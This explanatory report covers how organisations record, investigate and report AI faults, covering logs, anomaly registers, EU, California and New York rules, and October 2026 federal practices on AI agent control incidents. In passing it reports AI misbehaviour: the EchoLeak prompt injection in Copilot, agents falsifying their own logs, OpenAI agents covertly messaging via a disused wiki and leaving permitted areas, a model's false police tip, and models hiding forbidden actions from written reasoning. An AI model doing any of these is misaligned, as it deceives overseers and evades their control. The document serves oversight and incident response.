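A careful reader could have stopped the release based on this entry alone, because the change affected only paper forms and the tests included none.

The record must name the version to return to, and someone has to make sure that version still runs. A supplier may switch off an old version when it releases a new one, so the office's contract should state how long the old one will stay available.

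Users need to know about some changes too. Cabrera and colleagues cite research showing that an update can cause new mistakes when the system no longer behaves as its users expect. Suppose the old form reader left an amount blank when it could not read the handwriting. Caseworkers would have learned to check the blanks and trust the numbers. The new version always fills in a number, so caseworkers with that habit would miss the amounts it misreads. A one-sentence notice to staff on 8 June could have warned them of the change.

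Engineers may object that nobody reads these records and that filling them in slows work down. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose that software fill in most of each record during a release by copying version numbers, settings and test results from the systems that already hold them. The software could also block a release when something is missing or out of date. Their examples include a known hazard with no entry on what the developer has done about it, and a safety filter that is older than the one it replaces. The benefits office could block any update whose tests leave out the type of form it affects.

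A blocking rule makes the record matter even if nobody would otherwise read it. But software can check whether a field is filled in more easily than whether the entry is true, so a hurried engineer could get past the rule by typing "not applicable". Sidhpurwala and colleagues have not tested their proposal, so it is unclear how often people would do this.

### What a runtime log needs to contain

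A log should let an investigator follow one decision from the original input to the final action. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model's final answer. Here is an entry for the woman with £85:

| Field | Sample entry | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 June 2026, 09:14:32 | To put events in order |
| Claim | 48213, with no name or address | To find the person affected |
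| Original record | Scan 48213-A | To see what the claimant wrote |
| Component output | Form reader 4.2: money available "8500" | To find where the error entered |
| Instructions | Version 12 | To rule out a changed prompt |
| Model and settings | Triage model 3.0, temperature 0, seed 7 | To repeat the decision |
| Information from other systems | Claims database: no earlier claim | To see what else the model used |
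| Model's written reasoning | "Savings are above the limit for urgent help" | To suggest where to look |
| Output and action | "Standard"; placed in the 15-day queue | To see the effect |
| Later human action | Moved to urgent, 10 June, 14:15 | To count how often staff correct the system |

With these fields, someone can find the fault in a few minutes by comparing the scan with the form reader's output. If the log contained only the label, they would have to check the form reader, the model, the instructions and the database.

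Records for AI agents need more fields because agents use tools and change things in the world. Ezell and colleagues would also record what the agent tried to do with each tool, what the tool returned, any errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before and after. For example, a shopping agent might buy the wrong item because the basket already contained something from an earlier session, and a log of the agent's clicks alone would not show this.

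EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led the assistant to reveal private information. Ezell and colleagues could work out from public sources that the software had failed to filter the email. To establish why the model followed the hidden instructions, and whether the fix was adequate, they would have needed a full log with the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change records for Microsoft's defences.

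### Why the same input may give a different output

An engineer studying a wrong answer will usually try to reproduce it. This may not work with a language model, because the model usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choices are, and a number called the seed determines their particular sequence. Ezell and colleagues therefore list both among the details to record, along with the exact version of the system.

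If nobody recorded these settings, the engineer has to repeat the request until the fault reappears. If the fault appears in 5% of attempts, there is a 60% chance that she won't see it in ten attempts, and she needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even the right settings may not reproduce the fault if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model, or if the model consulted a web page that has since changed. The log should therefore contain what the model received, not just a link to it.

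### Keeping the original beside the model's version

In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published logging guidance for federal agencies, including a principle for AI that applies more widely. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA treats AI outputs as derived data, not authoritative records of events. Agencies should preserve the link between the original record and the AI's output, with enough detail for someone to review, reproduce and challenge the result.

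CISA wrote this about AI tools that help security staff analyse logs, but the principle also applies to the benefits office. The scan is the original record and "8500" is derived from it. An office that threw away its scans to save space would be left with thousands of plausible amounts and no way to tell which were wrong. Similarly, if an AI summary replaces the recording of a medical consultation or a police interview, nobody can later show that the summary was inaccurate.

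CISA also recommends keeping records of AI systems themselves. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) lists the recommended records as users' prompts, system prompts, outputs, agents' decisions and actions, and where the model came from. Barmettler's company sells logging services to agencies, so he has an interest in making the task look large, but the list closely matches the one from Ezell and colleagues.

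### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

A log is useful only if it still exists when someone notices the fault. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can arrange for the company to store nothing. These limits protect privacy, but if a fault takes three months to notice, a 30-day log from when it began will already be gone. An organisation that uses such a service may have to keep its own copy.

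Organisations often discover too late which records they have. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes incidents involving employees' unauthorised use of AI tools, in which clients take three days to report that they cannot find their logs or never kept them. Any organisation can check for this problem by trying to reconstruct a decision from last month. CISA warns in its guidance that a log may exist and still be useless if the data arrives late, lacks details or has unreliable times.

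Keeping everything forever isn't practical. In 2021 the US government ordered federal agencies to keep far more logs to help defend against cyberattacks. By the August 2023 deadline, 20 of 23 agencies had not reached the required level, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). Agencies blamed technical difficulties and a lack of staff, among other problems.

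The government replaced the order in May 2026. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, Vought (2026), the director of the White House budget office, conceded that storing vast amounts of data without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. He now requires agencies to keep logs immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Older logs can go into cheaper storage that takes longer to search.

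How long to keep an AI system's logs depends on how long a fault could stay hidden and how long people have to challenge a decision. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping all logs for a standard period, and longer where an incident is more likely or would do more harm, such as when an agent handles someone's finances. The benefits office might keep its logs until the appeal deadline has passed.

Privacy is the strongest objection to detailed logs. The office's logs would describe people's money, health and families, and a thief or a curious employee could do a lot of damage with them. Storing the technical details separately from the content would reduce the risk. Staff could do most of the investigation with only the time, claim number, component versions and label. They could search these freely but would have to give a reason before opening a scan. Some risk would remain, because a claim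 number can still be traced to a person.

### Keeping logs out of an agent's reach

An investigator also has to know that nobody has altered the log. A common method uses a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. If someone changes "8500" to "85", the hash no longer matches. Each new entry can include the hash of the one before it, so anyone altering an old entry would have to recalculate every later hash to avoid detection. If the organisation keeps a copy of the latest hash somewhere else, it can detect even those changes. Vought expects agencies at the "advanced" level of his scheme to hash their logs regularly.

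A hash shows that a log entry has not changed since the computer stored it, but an entry that was false when stored also has a valid hash. AI agents may be able to falsify their own logs, as Wijk and colleagues found after the Hugging Face break-in. A separate program should therefore record what the agent does, using an account the agent cannot access. The log can also include the agent's own notes, but an investigator should treat them as claims to check.

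CISA regards the logging system as critical to security, because an attacker who controls it can hide an attack or plant false evidence. For the same reason, the passwords for the log and the monitoring tools should be kept where the agent cannot read them.

### An anomaly register and the authority to stop

On Wednesday 10 June the woman with £85 phones the benefits office to ask why nobody has contacted her. A caseworker opens the scan, sees the mistake and moves her claim to the urgent queue. In many offices nothing more would be done, so she would get help but the next 12 people that day would go into the wrong queue.

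With an anomaly register, the caseworker also spends two minutes on an entry:

| Field | Register entry AN-57 |
|---|---|
| Reported | 10 June 2026, 14:20, by a caseworker |
| What happened | Form shows £85.00, system shows £8,500; claim labelled standard |
| Severity | High: people may have no money for food |
| Owner | Claims systems manager |
| Decision due | 11 June, 14:20 |
| Findings | 11 June: 3 of 20 paper claims checked have the same error; form reader changed on 8 June (CH-118) |
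| Decision | 11 June, 13:50: return to form reader 4.1 |
| Close when | Staff have corrected all affected claims, added paper forms to the tests and told the supplier |

The severity rating should reflect what could happen if the fault recurred and nobody caught it, rather than what happened this time. The woman received her money only a day or so late, so the entry would rank as trivial if it were rated by outcome alone.

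| Severity | Meaning | Decision due | Who may stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Odd, but nobody could lose money, care or rights | 30 days | Owner |
| Medium | Could cause a wrong decision that staff would put right in time | 5 working days | Owner |
| High | Someone could come to serious harm before staff put it right | 24 hours | Any supervisor on duty |

Stopping the system should require less authority than restarting it, because harm may continue while a supervisor hesitates. This rule is workable if the office's caseworkers can still sort claims by hand for a day or two. The office also needs a default for when the deadline passes without a decision. If the default is to return to the previous version, the owner has to justify keeping the current one. This default will sometimes interrupt a system that was working properly, so it makes sense only for high-severity entries.

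OpenAI could have used a rule like this for the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But keeping a register doesn't ensure that people take reports seriously, because an owner under pressure to keep a system running can mark every entry "low".

Too many reports can also bury the important ones. The office can limit this by merging reports of the same fault and keeping a count, which is also useful information. The owner should be able to close an entry without acting on it, as long as she gives a reason.

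Managers sometimes worry that a written list of known problems will be used against them later. Wityak told Help Net Security that this does happen, and that such a list can affect insurance cover as well as regulators' decisions. She advises organisations to record why they decided not to act yet, what protects people in the meantime and when they will review the decision. An organisation will find a considered decision easier to defend than a warning that someone wrote down and forgot.

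Some entries should reach people outside the organisation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe an imaginary health chatbot that users trick into giving dangerous advice by mentioning celebrities' wellness habits. The developer gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter and the system prompt, and publishes an updated system card with the number and the parts it changed. Developers may fear that this will help attackers, so Sidhpurwala and colleagues would publish the general type of hazard and share the exact wording of an attack only with trusted people. In the benefits example, the supplier could use a notice like this to warn every other office that had installed version 4.2.

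### Correcting the affected claims

When the office returns to the old form reader on Thursday 11 June, the fault stops, but 48 people have received the wrong label in four days and only one of those labels has been corrected. The log shows that the new version read 800 paper forms. Staff run the old version on the stored scans and find that the two versions read different amounts in 150 claims.

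Caseworkers open those 150 scans, which takes about five hours at two minutes each. The decimal point is missing in 120 of them, and the other 30 involve handwriting that was read differently. The office moves the remaining 47 people to the urgent queue and phones them on Friday. Those who applied on Monday have waited four working days instead of one. Without the scans and version numbers, staff would have had to ask claimants for the amounts or wait for complaints.

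The comparison finds only claims on which the two versions disagree. It misses any claim that both misread in the same way, so staff should also check a small random sample of the other 650. The office then tells the budget team that the weekly count of urgent claims was too low, and adds paper forms with pence to its tests. The supplier's next version will probably read handwriting better too, and the added forms will let the office check whether it keeps the decimal point.

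### When systems act faster than people can review

The benefits office had time to use its records because the model only sorted claims. If the system had rejected applications automatically, the same fault would have caused it to deny people money within seconds, and the caseworker's report would have come too late to help them. This problem arises constantly with agents that send emails, move money or change software.

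People cannot review everything such an agent does. If it takes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer can check 30, the organisation would need 20 reviewers per agent, all doing the monotonous watching that Bainbridge warned about. CISA's guidance limits human review to actions with material operational, legal or privacy consequences. If 5% of the agent's actions had such consequences, one reviewer could check them all.

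This works only if the software can identify the consequential actions and hold them until someone approves. An agent could still do harm through many small steps, none of which seems important enough to hold, so the organisation also needs automatic limits, such as a maximum number of payments per hour or a block on connections to unfamiliar computers. It can use the change record and the anomaly register to help set those limits, because they show what normal activity looks like and what has gone wrong before.

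Other AI models can read logs faster than people can, and OpenAI used them to search millions of past runs. The models' findings are also derived data, so a person has to check the important ones against the original logs, along with some logs in which the models found nothing.

### Do these records reduce incidents?

The evidence that these records help is mostly indirect. Cabrera and colleagues measured accuracy on 30 items in a simulated task, not harm in a real service. Ezell and colleagues and Sidhpurwala and colleagues explain what to record but don't test whether organisations that record it do better. Chen and colleagues found faster repairs where engineers had a troubleshooting guide, but those problems may simply have been easier. The American logging programme measured how many agencies complied, not how many attacks they stopped. None of this work compared AI incident rates in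 organisations with and without the records.

Such a comparison would be difficult because good records make more incidents visible. Suppose two benefits offices each have ten faults in a year. If the office with a register notices eight and the other notices two, a simple count would make the office with the register look four times worse. Organisations that keep good records probably also have more staff and more careful managers, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of the records.

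Researchers could avoid both problems by introducing the records in randomly chosen offices first and planting harmless faults in every office. For example, they could add invented claims with the wrong amounts and measure how long each office took to notice, find the cause and identify every invented claim. This would show whether the records shorten the delays. It would be weaker evidence of whether a manager would stop a real system despite the consequences, since the staff would know that researchers were running tests and that no claimant was waiting for money.

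## What records do laws and official guidance require?

The law requires extensive records from companies that build high-risk AI systems, and fewer from developers of the most capable models. It requires less of the organisations that use these systems and models. Most duties to report a fault to a government apply only after the fault has caused serious harm, and the American guidance that covers near misses is voluntary. The EU has postponed its most detailed rules until at least December 2027.

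### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. These include tools that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and an organisation that uses it a "deployer".

| Record | Who keeps it | Contents | How long |
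|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | Design, signed test reports, changes over the system's lifetime, plan for monitoring it after release | 10 years after release |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider, who gives them to deployers | Purpose, accuracy, known circumstances that create risks, how to read the logs | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
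| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | Events that help people identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months |

These rules cover pre-release documents, change records and runtime logs, but they do not specifically require an anomaly register. Authorities can demand the technical documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. Deployers receive the instructions, and providers of most systems classed as high-risk because of their use must also enter the instructions in a public EU database, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and migration.

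Article 12 states the purpose of the logs but lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. It is therefore unclear whether a benefits office's log must include the amount that a form reader passed to the model or only the model's final label. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. In the Dutch childcare case, the misuse of nationality data took about seven years to come to light, and by then a six-month log would have covered only a small share of the affected families.

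None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring or benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. A benefits office that installed its system in 2026 could have four years before the rules apply to it.

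The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies use a simpler form for their technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which leaves the first providers three months to use it.

One change requires an AI system's original provider to tell any company that turns the system into a high-risk one about "known limitations and failure modes" and to supply enough documentation to assess compliance. This could fill a gap in what developers tell their customers, but the duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A provider may therefore be able to avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of use.

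### Reporting serious incidents in the EU

Providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). It falls to ten days if someone has died, and to two if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. If the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the report usually goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The AI Office can order that company to keep any data and documents needed for an investigation.

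Article 73 of the Act also protects evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. A provider that wants to roll back a faulty version quickly should therefore save a copy of it first.

Article 26(5) requires deployers to report some faults that have not yet harmed anyone. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use of a system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights to an unacceptable degree, it must inform the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. This threshold is lower than the one described by Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm and says that the duty to report begins only with a serious incident. The lower threshold could matter a great deal for early warnings, but it depends on the deployer recognising what a small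 fault might lead to.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Rules already in force require providers of general-purpose models to document each model for the AI Office and for companies that build on the model. Most large developers do this by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. The code includes a form with fields for the model's size, design, training data, intended uses and energy consumption. The form shows which answers go to companies that build on the model and which go only to authorities that ask for them. Signatories agree to update the form when the model changes and to keep old versions until ten years after the model's release.

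Providers of the most capable models must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. According to Hennis, the code sets deadlines similar to those for high-risk systems, and OpenAI has signed it. The public does not automatically see the form or the incident reports, so an organisation that only uses a finished product may learn nothing from either.

### California and New York

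California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. The report must state the model's release date, intended uses, general restrictions on use and supported languages. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders were involved.

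A housing association could check such a report to see whether a model supports Polish. But a developer can list a language as supported without saying how well the model performs in it, so the association would still have to test the model on its own repair requests.

Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from these documents if they explain what type of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 sets no minimum period for keeping runtime logs.

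A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The report does not have to include the cause, the model version or any logs. If the developer learns more, it may amend the report but does not have to.

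CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, possibly with trade secrets removed. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. The totals may show how common such incidents are, but a customer could not use them to find out whether a particular supplier had one.

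New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that amendments signed in March 2026 brought the act closer to California's law and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services power to make detailed rules. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* adds that the new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for these reports, as California's emergency office can.

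All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they don't shorten the time before that, which can be the longest part of the delay. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI informed Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened.

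Suppose a reportable incident also goes unnoticed for 72 days. The developer would have to report it to California by day 87 and, if it confirmed the incident at once, to New York by day 75. If monitoring had caught it in a week, the deadlines would fall on days 22 and 10. Better detection would bring the report forward by 65 days in either state, while New York's shorter deadline brings it forward by 12. Developers also have a perverse incentive to look less hard for incidents, because they would then have fewer to report.

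### Ten federal practices for AI agents

Three American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA, published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents in which AI agents escape from tests. Several companies had already disclosed that their own agents had done so. The agencies use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because an executive order required the change, according to ExecutiveGov.

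The practices introduce two definitions, according to a lawyer's summary in the National Law Review. A *control incident* occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on their task or the controls that keep them under human oversight. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

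| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Give agents only the access they need; assess the risks before a run; hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Define what each agent may do; keep agents away from logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserving evidence; 6. Shutting down | Keep the model, its written reasoning and any blocked actions; pause similar agents |
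| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Telling affected parties; 9. Telling the government; 10. Telling the public | Share timelines with the organisations affected; volunteer information about near misses |

Several of the practices address problems that arose around the Hugging Face break-in. Operators should restart agents only after senior leaders accept the risk, and should record the decision and the risk accepted. When OpenAI's security tests resumed in July, the leaders responsible for incident response had not realized that agents were communicating. A risk assessment before the restart might have revealed this, but only if staff who knew about the messages had contributed.

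Investigators should also have people verify key facts, and should cross-check those facts with models from a different family than the one under investigation. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read logs of an attack in which that model had taken part.

In the guidance, the agencies also warn that fixing a fault during training can make later faults harder to detect. For example, if developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a forbidden action, it may learn to stop mentioning the action but keep taking it. The agencies therefore advise operators to choose a recovery method that neither reinforces nor hides the behaviour.

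The agencies' definition of "uninstructed" excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions, so an attack that used the EchoLeak weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot would not count as a control incident. An organisation could handle such an attack under its ordinary cybersecurity procedures. But when staff first notice strange behaviour, they may not know whether an attacker caused it, so they need to preserve the same evidence either way.

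TechRadar's article, by an executive at a security company, also criticises the practices for neglecting victims. It counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. None of those parties was training or testing agents at the time, so the guidance was not written for them. The criticism is partly unfair, since practice 8 asks developers to notify organisations whose systems their agents entered. But victims also need their own records, and the article sensibly recommends that organisations keep their account and system logs, which an outside agent does not write.

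The ten practices are voluntary. The National Law Review predicts they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them force in lawsuits and contracts. It also advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that the findings stay legally privileged. That may be prudent for the company, but it could keep people harmed by a fault, and others using the same system, from learning what caused it.

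### The evidence that investigators still lack

NIST has also published a report, IR 8621, on a workshop it held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. According to ExecutiveGov, they identified several gaps:

- Ordinary security monitoring may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent.
- AI systems can give different outputs in similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce.
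- Suppliers, cloud companies and resellers may hold the technical records and control the means of repair.

Participants recommended that contracts include access to evidence, incident notification and audit rights. This is probably the most useful suggestion for an organisation that buys AI, because the organisation can act on it without waiting for a new law. A benefits office could require its supplier to keep each old version for three months, report known faults within a week and hand over component logs on request. But a small office may have little power to negotiate with a large supplier, and would do better to buy jointly with others.

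MeriTalk reports that participants also thought keeping prompts and outputs for investigators conflicted with protecting the private information in them. NIST plans to revise its guidance on incident response and may add a section on misuse and malfunction, which would cover harmful outputs from systems that nobody has attacked. It may also update its guidance on logs. It has set no deadlines for this work.

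Japan's AI Safety Institute warns in *AI-IRS*, its guide to AI incident response, that if staff cannot see why a system made its decisions, they may not know how far an incident extends and may shut down more than necessary. An office that could identify the 800 paper forms read by a faulty component would not need to suspend its online claims as well.

### Two small faults under these rules

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office spots one of the wrong labels caused by the missing decimal point and moves the claim to the urgent queue the same morning, so nobody is harmed. Suppose also that the office is in the EU and that the high-risk rules are in force and cover its system. Whether they cover it is arguable, because the Act covers tools that assess eligibility for benefits and this one only decides the order in which claims are reviewed.

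The table compares this mistake with a real event that worried people more: OpenAI's agents using a disused German wiki as a message board.

| Rules | Wrong label, corrected in time | Agents posting on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Recorded in the automatic log; reported only if it reveals a wider risk | Not covered |
| AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Neither | Neither, on Hennis's reading |
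| California's SB 53 | Neither | Probably neither |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Neither | Probably neither |
| October 2026 practices (voluntary) | Neither | Both, as a control incident or near-miss |

The wrong label may become reportable once staff check other claims. On 11 June the office found the same error in three of 20 paper claims, which would have given it reason to believe that normal use of the system could leave people without money for food. Article 26(5) might then have required it to inform the supplier and the authority and to suspend the system. If nobody had checked the other claims, the office would have known of only one mistake, already corrected, and would have had no clear reason to report it.

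Hennis argues that the wiki episode falls below the EU's threshold because it caused no death, serious damage or disruption of infrastructure, and no published account indicates a breach of fundamental rights. He acknowledges that this is his own reading of the text, not a regulator's ruling.

Even the Hugging Face break-in does not clearly meet California's definition. On the published facts, it killed or injured nobody and did not cause the billion dollars of damage that would make it a catastrophe. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Settling that legal question could take longer than the 15 days a developer has to report.

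### Would lower thresholds catch more early warnings?

These cases support the criticism that binding rules miss early warnings. In May and June, OpenAI's staff had evidence that agents were communicating and leaving their permitted area, but California's law did not clearly require them to tell anyone. The October practices would cover such events, but a company can choose not to share information about them. A regulator that received reports of similar near misses from several developers might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

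The main argument against lower thresholds is that regulators would receive too many reports to read. The benefits office's model normally mislabels 4% of its 1,000 daily claims, or 40 a day. If the office had to report each one, it would send about 10,000 reports a year, and 100 such offices would send a million. At five minutes per report, the regulator would need about 50 full-time staff just to read them. The faulty form reader would add 12 wrong labels a day to the usual 40 from each office, and the regulator could easily miss the increase.

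That objection is much weaker if organisations report faults rather than individual wrong outputs. The office would record the missing decimal point once in its anomaly register, however many claims it affected. If each of the 100 offices reported ten high-severity entries a year, the regulator would receive 1,000 reports. Spending two hours on each would take little more than one full-time employee.

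A low threshold for reporting could still discourage people from looking for faults, especially if reports might lead to fines or lawsuits. One alternative is to share early warnings outside the formal reporting system. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notifications to an authority from a continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers and governments. Companies may be more candid in such an exchange, but they can also leave out embarrassing information.

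Another option is to require organisations to record far more than they report, as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already does for breaches of personal data. An organisation must document every breach, even one too minor to report, and the regulator can ask to see the records. A similar rule for AI would require the benefits office to keep its anomaly register without sending every entry to the government. It would also make it harder for a company to claim after a disaster that nobody had seen any warning signs.

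If an office keeps its records to itself, nobody else can learn from them. For a product with many customers, it is usually best to send minor reports to the supplier, which can compare them and recognise that 20 offices have the same problem with decimal points. The supplier could then send the regulator one report about the pattern. This would not work for agents that a developer is testing internally, because the supplier and the user are the same company. The case for reporting near misses to an outside body is stronger for those agents, and the number of reports should be manageable because only a few companies train them.
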